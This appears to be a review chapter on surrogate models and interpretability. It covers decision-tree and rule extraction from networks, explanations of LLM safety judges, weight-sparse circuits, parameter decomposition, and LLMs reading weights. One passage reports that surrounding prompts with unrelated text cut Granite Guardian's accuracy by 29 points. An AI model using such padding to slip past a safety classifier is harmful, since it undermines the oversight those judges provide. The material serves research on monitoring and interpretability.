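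### Combinations of attributes

The main regressions in these studies leave out interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for them in 13 models that rated the anxiety and depression of people with different identities. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted in every model. For example, ten models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the separate effects of the two labels predicted, although a further check found this pattern in only a few models.

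Interactions also appeared in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), where language models played jurors. Emotional appeals and remorse softened their judgements more when the defendant was the kind of person the juror would sympathise with.

Freedman and Toni found little sign of such interactions in their data. They also built a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination of differences between the options, which in principle can represent any interaction. It predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the regression. But this is a weak test, because the 400 pairs used for fitting were spread over 232 possible trade-offs. The table relied heavily on an additive formula where it had few examples.

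### Artificial attributes

Outside such experiments, someone has to judge from trial results how safe a drug is. A regression fitted to ready-made ratings such as "safety: high" can't show how a model makes that judgement. Freedman and Toni repeated their experiment with six attributes of hospital cybersecurity plans, again using ready-made ratings. The regressions predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

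Roy and colleagues tested decisions closer to ordinary ones by editing the text of résumés. For a software job, for example, they could remove the phrase showing database experience and leave the rest unchanged. They made 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked four models to evaluate each one 20 times, both with a score out of 100 and with a decision to shortlist or reject.

In regressions on the models' scores, the required qualifications had different effects from one another in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, compared with only 15 in logistic regressions on the shortlisting decisions. For one software job, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score MiniMax-M3 gave from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version of the résumé every time. A logistic regression fitted only to those decisions could not detect that the missing qualifications affected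 the model's assessment, because the data would contain no rejections.

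## Experiments extracting rules from neural networks

A neural network, like a language model, will decide as many invented cases as an experimenter supplies. Researchers were already using this in the 1990s to turn trained networks into small decision trees. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a method called TREPAN. For a bank's network, it would work like this:

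1. Show the network every past applicant and replace the true outcomes with the network's answers.
2. Find the question, such as "At least two missed payments?", that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals.
3. On each side of that question, invent more applicants who would end up there, have the network label them, and find the next question.
4. Stop when nearly everyone who reaches a branch gets the same answer, or when the tree has 15 questions.

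The invented cases make up for the shortage of data deep in a tree. If 1,000 applicants pass through four questions, only about 60 reach each branch, so the choice of a fifth question may reflect chance. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases for every question. But it draws the value of each input separately, so it could invent a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience and add questions that only distinguish between such impossible applicants.

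The table compares TREPAN's trees with the networks and with ordinary trees trained on the true outcomes:

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (where genes start) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

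TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small. For protein-coding DNA, the ordinary tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10, though some of TREPAN's questions combined several conditions, as in "Are at least two of these three things true?"

On the promoter data, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network it was copying. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree was right in about 60% of the cases the network got wrong, but was wrong in an even larger number of cases the network got right. Such a tree might be a decent replacement for the network, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the network goes wrong.

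### When one decision leads to the next

A bank's network judges each applicant separately, but a game-playing network's moves affect which positions it faces next. If a decision tree copies such a network imperfectly, one wrong move can lead to a position that the network would never have reached, so the tree's training data contain no example of what to do there.

An older method, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the tree play. It records the positions the tree reaches, adds the move the network would have made in each to the data, and fits a new tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which improves on DAGGER by giving more weight to positions where a wrong move does a lot of harm.

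VIPER weights each position by the future reward expected after the network's move minus the reward expected after the worst possible move. Suppose the network's move leads to 100 further points in each of two positions, while the worst move leads to 98 in the first and none in the second. The weights are 2 and 100, so VIPER draws the second position 50 times as often when it fits the decision tree.

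Counting disagreements without such weights can favour the wrong surrogate. Suppose a network steers a delivery robot straight ahead 99 times and then brakes in front of a wall. A surrogate that never brakes makes the same decision 99% of the time but crashes the robot. Another surrogate might take a different road and disagree with the network at most steps, but arrive only a minute late.

Bastani and colleagues proved that the mismatch can be extreme. In their example, one policy receives no reward even though its share of disagreements shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, while another receives almost the maximum reward despite disagreeing on a fixed share of its decisions.

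VIPER's trees, which had fewer than 1,000 nodes, performed perfectly on Atari Pong, a simpler version of Pong, and a task in which a cart balances a pole. Their inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and speed, so the trees did not have to process screen images.

The main aim was a policy that a computer could check. For the simpler version of Pong, the checking software found a case in which the tree would lose. Bastani and colleagues made the paddle slightly longer and could then prove that the tree never loses. That proof does not cover the original network, because the network may move differently from the tree in some positions.

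*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a VIPER tree can still be too deep for a person to work through. VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. The extracted trees also perform poorly when the network isn't something a tree can imitate, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021).

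### Trees and regressions fitted to the same networks

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compared decision trees with regressions as copies of the same game-playing networks. They used three training algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) and three games: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft softly. They recorded the networks' moves over 1,000 games and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to those moves.

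The surrogates then played the games themselves. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the network's score:

| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
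| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The A2C networks for the two Atari games are missing because they always made the same move, so any surrogate could copy them perfectly.

Linear regression did so badly because it treats the numbers that label the moves as quantities. In Lunar Lander, 1 means firing the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If a network fires the left engine in half of a group of similar positions and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts 2, the main engine, which the network never fired in those positions. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each move and choosing the highest.

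An earlier paper seems to be a first version of this study, since it shares two authors, both Atari games and much of its text with *ReShap*. In that paper, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted the surrogates to far fewer cases. They used one case for each pair of possible moves, which gave 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. Both papers found surrogates whose fidelity was a poor guide to their scores:

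| Surrogate | Network | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Lunar Lander, DQN | 78.0% | 45.6% of the network's |
| Logistic regression | Lunar Lander, DQN | 73.0% | 198.4% of the network's |
| Logistic regression (earlier paper) | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 82.9% | well below the network's |
| Tree (earlier paper) | Road Runner, DQN | 54.7% | slightly above the network's |

The two Lunar Lander surrogates give the fairest comparison because they copy the same network. The other two surrogates copy different networks in different games, so comparing them can't show that a tree plays better than a regression of equal fidelity.

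If disagreements were independent of each other, a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity would get through 20 moves without one only about 2% of the time. Where the disagreements fall therefore matters, because a single wrong turn in Ms. Pac-Man can lead into a ghost.

Road Runner, by contrast, has 18 possible moves, and several may have nearly the same effect in a given position. A tree could choose a different move than the network almost half the time and lose few points. If the network plays badly, the tree's different choices may even be better.

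Unlike VIPER, *ReShap* fits its surrogates only to positions that the network reached. This may be partly why small errors added up in Lunar Lander.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense if the goal is to replace the network. But a surrogate that scores twice as much describes the network poorly, because it leaves out whatever made the network play badly. The 198.4% may also exaggerate the difference, since this was one of the weaker networks and its score may have been close to zero.

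### Rules about unnamed features

In Lunar Lander, the inputs are eight physical quantities, such as height, speed and angle. The first test in the tree for the PPO network is whether the craft is falling faster than 0.05. In one example, the craft is falling at 0.58 and hardly turning, and two tests later the tree's output is to fire the main engine. An engineer can judge whether that decision is sensible.

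The Ms. Pac-Man trees don't allow this, because their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, the tree chooses move 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above its cut-off of 0.81, and features 7 (0.00) and 11 (11.71) are below theirs. A reader can follow every step without learning whether feature 13 has to do with a ghost, a pellet or a corner of the maze. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put this decision into words, it only repeated which features were above or below their cut-offs.

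Such a tree describes how the 16 numbers lead to a move, but the step from the screen to those numbers is still hidden in weights. In Lipton's terms, a small tree like this is simulatable but not decomposable. The trees that were tested may not even be simulatable, because Qian and colleagues tested the full trees and cut them to a depth of three questions only for printing.

They also tested whether people could use a tree. They gave 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and the feature values for four positions, then asked them to work out the tree's move in each position and rate how much they trusted it. The earlier paper describes a similar test with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind these networks.

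One of the four questions in *ReShap* gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. The tree in the earlier paper uses the same features, with cut-offs of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. Each value is below its cut-off, so the answer is move 7. The new tree's example uses different features, with cut-offs of about 20 or less, so the test seems to have used the old tree.

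Whichever tree the test used, people could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without understanding anything about how the network plays. The test also didn't include a regression, so it can't show whether a tree is easier to use than a regression.

### Rules that end in a formula

Some systems choose an amount, such as how hard to brake, rather than a move from a list. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems with a mixture of rules and coefficients. Each rule's condition can be a weighted sum of several inputs, and the rule's result is a small linear formula.

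One of their examples is Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. If x is the car's position and v its speed, ORCAID reduces the network to two rules:

- in one region of positions and speeds, acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4;
- everywhere else, acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The car did as well with these rules as with the network. To find them, ORCAID groups the situations the network encounters, so that common ones don't dominate, and adds small random changes. It then fits a tree to the network's actions and merges neighbouring branches if a single formula fits both well enough. The rules are then run on their own, with the network's actions used as corrections, as in DAGGER.

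Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks. For five of them, the table shows each surrogate's score as a percentage of the network's, with the surrogate's size in brackets. Cubist is an older method whose rules also end in linear formulas.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
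| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's models were the smallest in all five tasks, though they didn't always play best. The counting method makes trees look larger than they are. For each outcome, it adds the number of inputs and the number of questions leading to it, so it counts shared questions repeatedly. In Mountain Car, a tree with a single question has one cut-off and two outcomes, but its size is counted as 6. The Mountain Car tree in the table is at most five questions deep, so it has at most 31 cut-offs and 32 outcomes. Those 63 numbers would still be more than ORCAID's 24, but far fewer than 185.

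On the double pendulum, two methods with equal fidelity also performed differently. ORCAID and Cubist had the same average squared error in copying the network's actions, 0.012, but ORCAID scored 103% and Cubist 69%. Cubist's score varied a lot between runs, so the true gap could be smaller. A small error at the wrong moment makes the pendulum fall over, and the average error doesn't measure when errors happen.

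The rules also helped find weaknesses in the networks. Swimmer is a jointed robot with a symmetrical body, so a rule that works when it bends one way should also work when it bends the other. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of the rules and let them override the network. In some runs this raised the score by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry.

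Six language models rated the surrogates on 15 questions meant to assess readability, and they usually rated ORCAID higher than trees and Cubist. No people took part. Two short formulas are probably easier to follow than a large tree, but nobody could work through the 3,215 numbers for Half Cheetah.

### A written summary of a language model's judgements

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, used language models to write the conditions of rules for text inputs. They studied two models that judge whether a text is harmful, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. Their first method, CLoVE, explains one judgement at a time.

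One of their examples is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the judge wrongly labels as harmful. CLoVE takes three steps:

1. A second language model suggests concepts that would support each label, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME, the local surrogate method, finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. Here they are "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
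3. A language model acting as a verifier removes any concept that these words don't support.

The result is a contrastive rule in which the text is harmful *because* it mentions cutting off heads and contains distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

The concepts are therefore hypotheses about the judge generated by another model, and only the words LIME selected connect them to what the judge did. The verifier checks that "cut off" fits the concept "distressing imagery", but not whether the judge would change its answer if the imagery were less distressing.

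The second method, GloVE, combines many such rules into a summary of the whole policy. It treats each concept as a point in a network of links, with arrows from the "because" concepts of a rule to its "despite" concepts. It then repeats four steps:

1. Group concepts with similar meanings, such as "stabbing" and "cutting off heads".
2. Have a language model suggest several common labels, such as "physical violence".
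3. Use a program called FactReasoner to estimate how likely each concept is to imply each label, and choose the label that covers the most concepts.
4. Replace the covered concepts with the label and keep their arrows.

At the end, each remaining concept becomes a rule, together with the "despite" concepts its arrows lead to. Oddly, a rule with "despite" concepts applies only if the text contains at least one of them. Under the rule "harmful if it requests a weapon, despite a video game context", a request for a real weapon would not count as harmful unless another rule covered it.

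Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to individual words. The table shows how often each summary agreed with the judge on seven collections of test prompts:

| Test prompts | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
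| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE did better for Granite Guardian, but neither method was clearly ahead for Llama Guard. The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Those datasets consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a summary that classified every request as harmful would probably do about as well.

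Summaries with equal fidelity can also differ greatly. On BeaverTails, the GloVE and GELPE summaries both agreed with Llama Guard 73% of the time, but their F1 scores were 0.70 and 0.16 respectively. The F1 score is low when a summary misses most of the harmful cases.

The FactReasoner check seems to improve fidelity for Granite Guardian. Without it, fidelity fell on six of the seven collections, including from 99% to zero on SimpleSafetyTests. The results for Llama Guard were mixed, and on OpenAIMod fidelity rose from 56% to 73% without the check.

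Gajcin and colleagues also tested the judges and the rules on rewritten prompts. When they surrounded the OpenAIMod prompts with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. They count this as a strength of the rules, but a faithful summary of the judge should have become less accurate too. Anyone who relied on the rules would not have learned that padding a prompt can make the judge less accurate.

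In the user study, 18 colleagues at IBM saw either GloVE's rules or GELPE's and predicted the judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was not significant, though participants found GloVE's rules more useful (p = 0.04).

Gajcin and colleagues say that participants struggled to understand the rules. Even someone who applied the rules perfectly would often have been wrong, because on XSTest GloVE matched Granite Guardian 74% of the time and Llama Guard 60%.

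### Different rules that fit equally well

On BeaverTails, GloVE and GELPE both matched 71% of Granite Guardian's decisions and had the same F1 scores, although GloVE explains the decisions by concepts and GELPE by single words. Since each is wrong on 29% of the prompts, they could contradict each other on up to 58%. Their equal fidelity gives no reason to believe one explanation over the other.

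Higher fidelity wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose one summary of a bank's network is "refuse everyone with two or more missed payments", another is "refuse everyone under 25", and the same people in the bank's files meet both conditions. Both summaries then match every decision, but the reason given to a refused applicant would depend on which summary the bank used. A high-fidelity rule summary can even make an unfair system look fair.

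Unlike the researchers in Harris County, an analyst studying a network can invent cases that the files lack. In the bank example, the analyst could test a 40-year-old applicant with two missed payments and a 22-year-old with none. If the network rejects only the 40-year-old, the age rule is wrong.

Such tests are harder with text because rewriting a prompt to remove one concept usually changes others too. A network's answers to strange invented cases may also reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

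If two descriptions agree on every possible case, as the rules and the network for mismatched tax records do, comparing their outputs cannot show which calculation a program performs. That requires looking inside the program.

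## Experiments that examine network weights directly

Several *tabular foundation models*, which are networks with general training on tables, make almost equally good predictions but arrive at them in different ways. A bank could give such a model data on past loans and some new applicants, and without further training the model would predict which applicants will repay. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 datasets. The models' average accuracies were 85.4%, 86.4% and 86.0%, respectively.

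The researchers found that a weighted vote nearly reproduces TabPFNv2's predictions. One late layer gives each past case a weight that reflects its similarity to the new one, and the rule adds up the weights for each outcome. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second defaulted, the rule gives a new applicant a 70% chance of repaying. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal values for each outcome and picks the outcome whose average is closest to the new case's values.

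To count as faithful on a dataset, a rule had to pass four tests:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. It agrees with the model's decisions much more often than chance. With two equally common outcomes, the threshold means agreeing on about 90% of cases.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network that the rule names.

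The vote passed on 40 datasets and the averaging rule on 43. A vote was also the closest match for Mitra, but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model, so it failed the second test.

The first three tests compare outputs, as any measure of fidelity does, but the fourth examines the network's internal workings. When Biloš and colleagues made the late layer of TabPFNv2 weight all past cases equally, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy also fell when they swapped the rules between the two models, by 33 points when they averaged TabPFNv2's internal values and by 40 points when they took a vote based on TabICLv2's attention.

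The rules also helped the researchers find weaknesses. If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote, changing the recorded outcomes of the most heavily weighted cases should mislead it, and it did. But Biloš and colleagues say they do not claim that the rules describe the network's internal computation. The voting rule uses the similarity weights without explaining how the network computes them, and explaining that would require studying the network's earlier layers.

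### Training networks to have few connections

Weights in ordinary networks are hard to read, partly because of superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained new networks at OpenAI to be easier to read. These were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about 999 in 1,000 weights were zero in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many units.

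The researchers then looked for *circuits*, the small parts of a network that do particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, a search procedure switched off as many parts as it could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which means the model typically gave the correct answer a probability of 86%. It switched off a part by freezing it at its average value, so the part no longer carried information about the input.

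Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance.

The simplest circuit they describe closes a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single unit or a channel that carries one number between layers, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The circuit works in three steps:

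1. In the first layer, one unit is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

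When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit, the model still did the task almost perfectly, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. When they removed only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply, so the circuit is also necessary. The quote circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning across ordinary code.

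The researchers found an unexpected mistake by studying another circuit. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. If each open bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two open brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

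The sparse models that contain these circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size also makes its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and had smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

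To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* that translate between its internal values and those of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry this change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

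### When a circuit misdescribes the network

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the network it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes. The search can therefore produce a circuit for a task the network never learned.

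In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name, but this shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on those sentences.

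Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. Unlike OpenAI's procedure, it set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up network weights suggests a reason for the problem. A search that removes many parts at once can remove parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the search treats them as irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change the answer. The commenter recommends removing random subsets, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. Gao and colleagues' second test gives some protection against this problem, since removing a circuit the network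 never used should do little harm. But it can't show that the circuit's parts work together in the full network as they do in isolation.

Other methods for finding circuits can have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a small artificial network whose workings were known. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs.

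### One description for one weight

Gao and colleagues explained circuits for chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether a single weight has one short description that holds across all kinds of text. For each weight, they did the following:

1. They set the weight to zero and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most.
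2. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs that each tried to identify when the weight matters.
3. They restored the weight only where a program said it mattered, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They then restored it only everywhere else.
4. They tested the best program on new text.

A program passes if restoring the weight where the program returns "yes" repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The program may return "yes" on no more than half of the text, because otherwise one that always returned "yes" would pass. One program that passed returns "yes" when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those words repaired all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere repaired none.

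The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

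Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Without the stricter test, the dense model would look more than half as readable as the sparse one.

The percentages changed by up to about 30 points when a different language model wrote the programs, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The programs also looked mainly at individual words and their neighbours, so they would miss a weight that matters only when, for example, a passage is about a person.

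Even a perfect score would show only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not which predictions it raises or lowers or how it combines with other weights. A regression coefficient does show how much an input adds to the total. The method does avoid one problem with dense networks, the arbitrary scale of hidden units. In the gap network, for example, removing a connection has the same effect however the programmer scales the unit.

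Descriptions of single weights can also add detail to a unit's description. One unit in OpenAI's model responds mostly to numbers. The method found separate descriptions for its nine incoming weights, some tied to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers.

### Splitting the weights into components

Few individual weights in dense models can be described on their own, so some researchers look for interpretable combinations of weights. *Parameter decomposition* splits each weight matrix into simpler components that add up to the original. Each component computes one weighted sum of the inputs and adds fixed multiples of that sum to the outputs.

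The gap network compares stated income x₁ with recorded income x₂. Its first layer has the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, which all belong to a single component. This component computes x₁ − x₂ and passes the result to the first unit and its negative to the second. For a stated income of 5 and a recorded income of 3, the units receive 2 and −2 and output 2 and 0.

A large matrix can be decomposed in endless ways, so a method needs some way to choose between them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for components such that as few as possible matter for any given input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. During training, their method, VPD, searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changes the output most. This guards against cancelling effects that can mislead a simpler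 search.

VPD split 24 matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, gives the example "the princess lost her crown" in its *Paper Summary*. Two groups of components help the model predict "her". One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other responds to "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

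The researchers also found a component that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and changed its output without retraining the model. The edited model then completed emoticons with an "o", producing shocked faces. According to Goodfire, the edit had about as few side effects as ordinary retraining, though it didn't perform quite as well.

The important components leave out a noticeable part of what the model does. The original model's loss is 2.71, and with all the components in place it is 2.72. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important components, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. This means the typical probability of the correct next word (or piece of a word) is 20% to 27% lower than in the original model. The original model had reached the same loss after 8% to 12% of its training.

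The decomposition also fails when a search for the most damaging removals runs long enough. After 160 steps, the model's predictions had moved about 30 times as far from the original as after 20 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable. A possible reason, suggested in the comment on Drori's post, is that an unrestricted search can exploit random noise to break even a correct description.

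*Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the work, described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A later comparison suggests that VPD itself may not be ready. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) gave a language model four texts in which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, the odd text was correctly identified 20% of the time with VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time with components from their own method, ASPD.

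ASPD ties each component to a feature of the network's internal values and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the output of the whole network. Cao and colleagues also used it on a model with eight billion parameters. However, they compared it with VPD on only one matrix in each model, and they ran VPD themselves.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The new units between the two matrices have few connections, as in OpenAI's sparse models, but the method doesn't require training a new language model. The researchers tested it on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the much smaller GPT-2. At equal fidelity, their circuits needed fewer connections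 than those of competing methods. They measured the size of circuits and the effects of removing parts, which doesn't establish how well a person could understand the new units.

### Language models as readers of weights

Reading a large network by hand is impractical if a person needs a day for one small circuit, but language models might do it faster. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra read and edited weights directly. Given a prompt that explained what each input stood for, Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights.

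In November 2026, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers per classifier. Claude had no tools, could not run the networks, and did not know the names of the datasets or classes.

Claude correctly calculated from the averages stored in one network that training had stopped after about three updates. It also recognised two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos of animals and vehicles. But it named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photos of fast food as well, and it concluded that a network which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had learned to recognise CIFAR-10's animals.

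Ahmed then reordered a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, moving the four vehicle classes from their usual places at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that these four belonged together. But it interpreted them using the usual class order, taking output 2 for a bird when it was now an airplane, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Claude got the grouping from the weights but apparently took the names from its memory of the dataset. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence.

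Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and Ahmed says they do not refute the report on Astra. They also show what a language model can do without the tools an auditor would normally provide. *Weight Oracles*, another project Ahmed mentions, trained language models specifically to read weights and let code do part of the calculation. These models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

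### Could anyone read a large network in full?

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a network. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and noted that the law requires some automated assessments to be explainable.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against prioritizing this work. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, the model could probably be far smaller. A summary of the main patterns would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers often lie.

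Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In one study, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a 70-billion-parameter model and found a group of units involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding readable features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many units at once, much as meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

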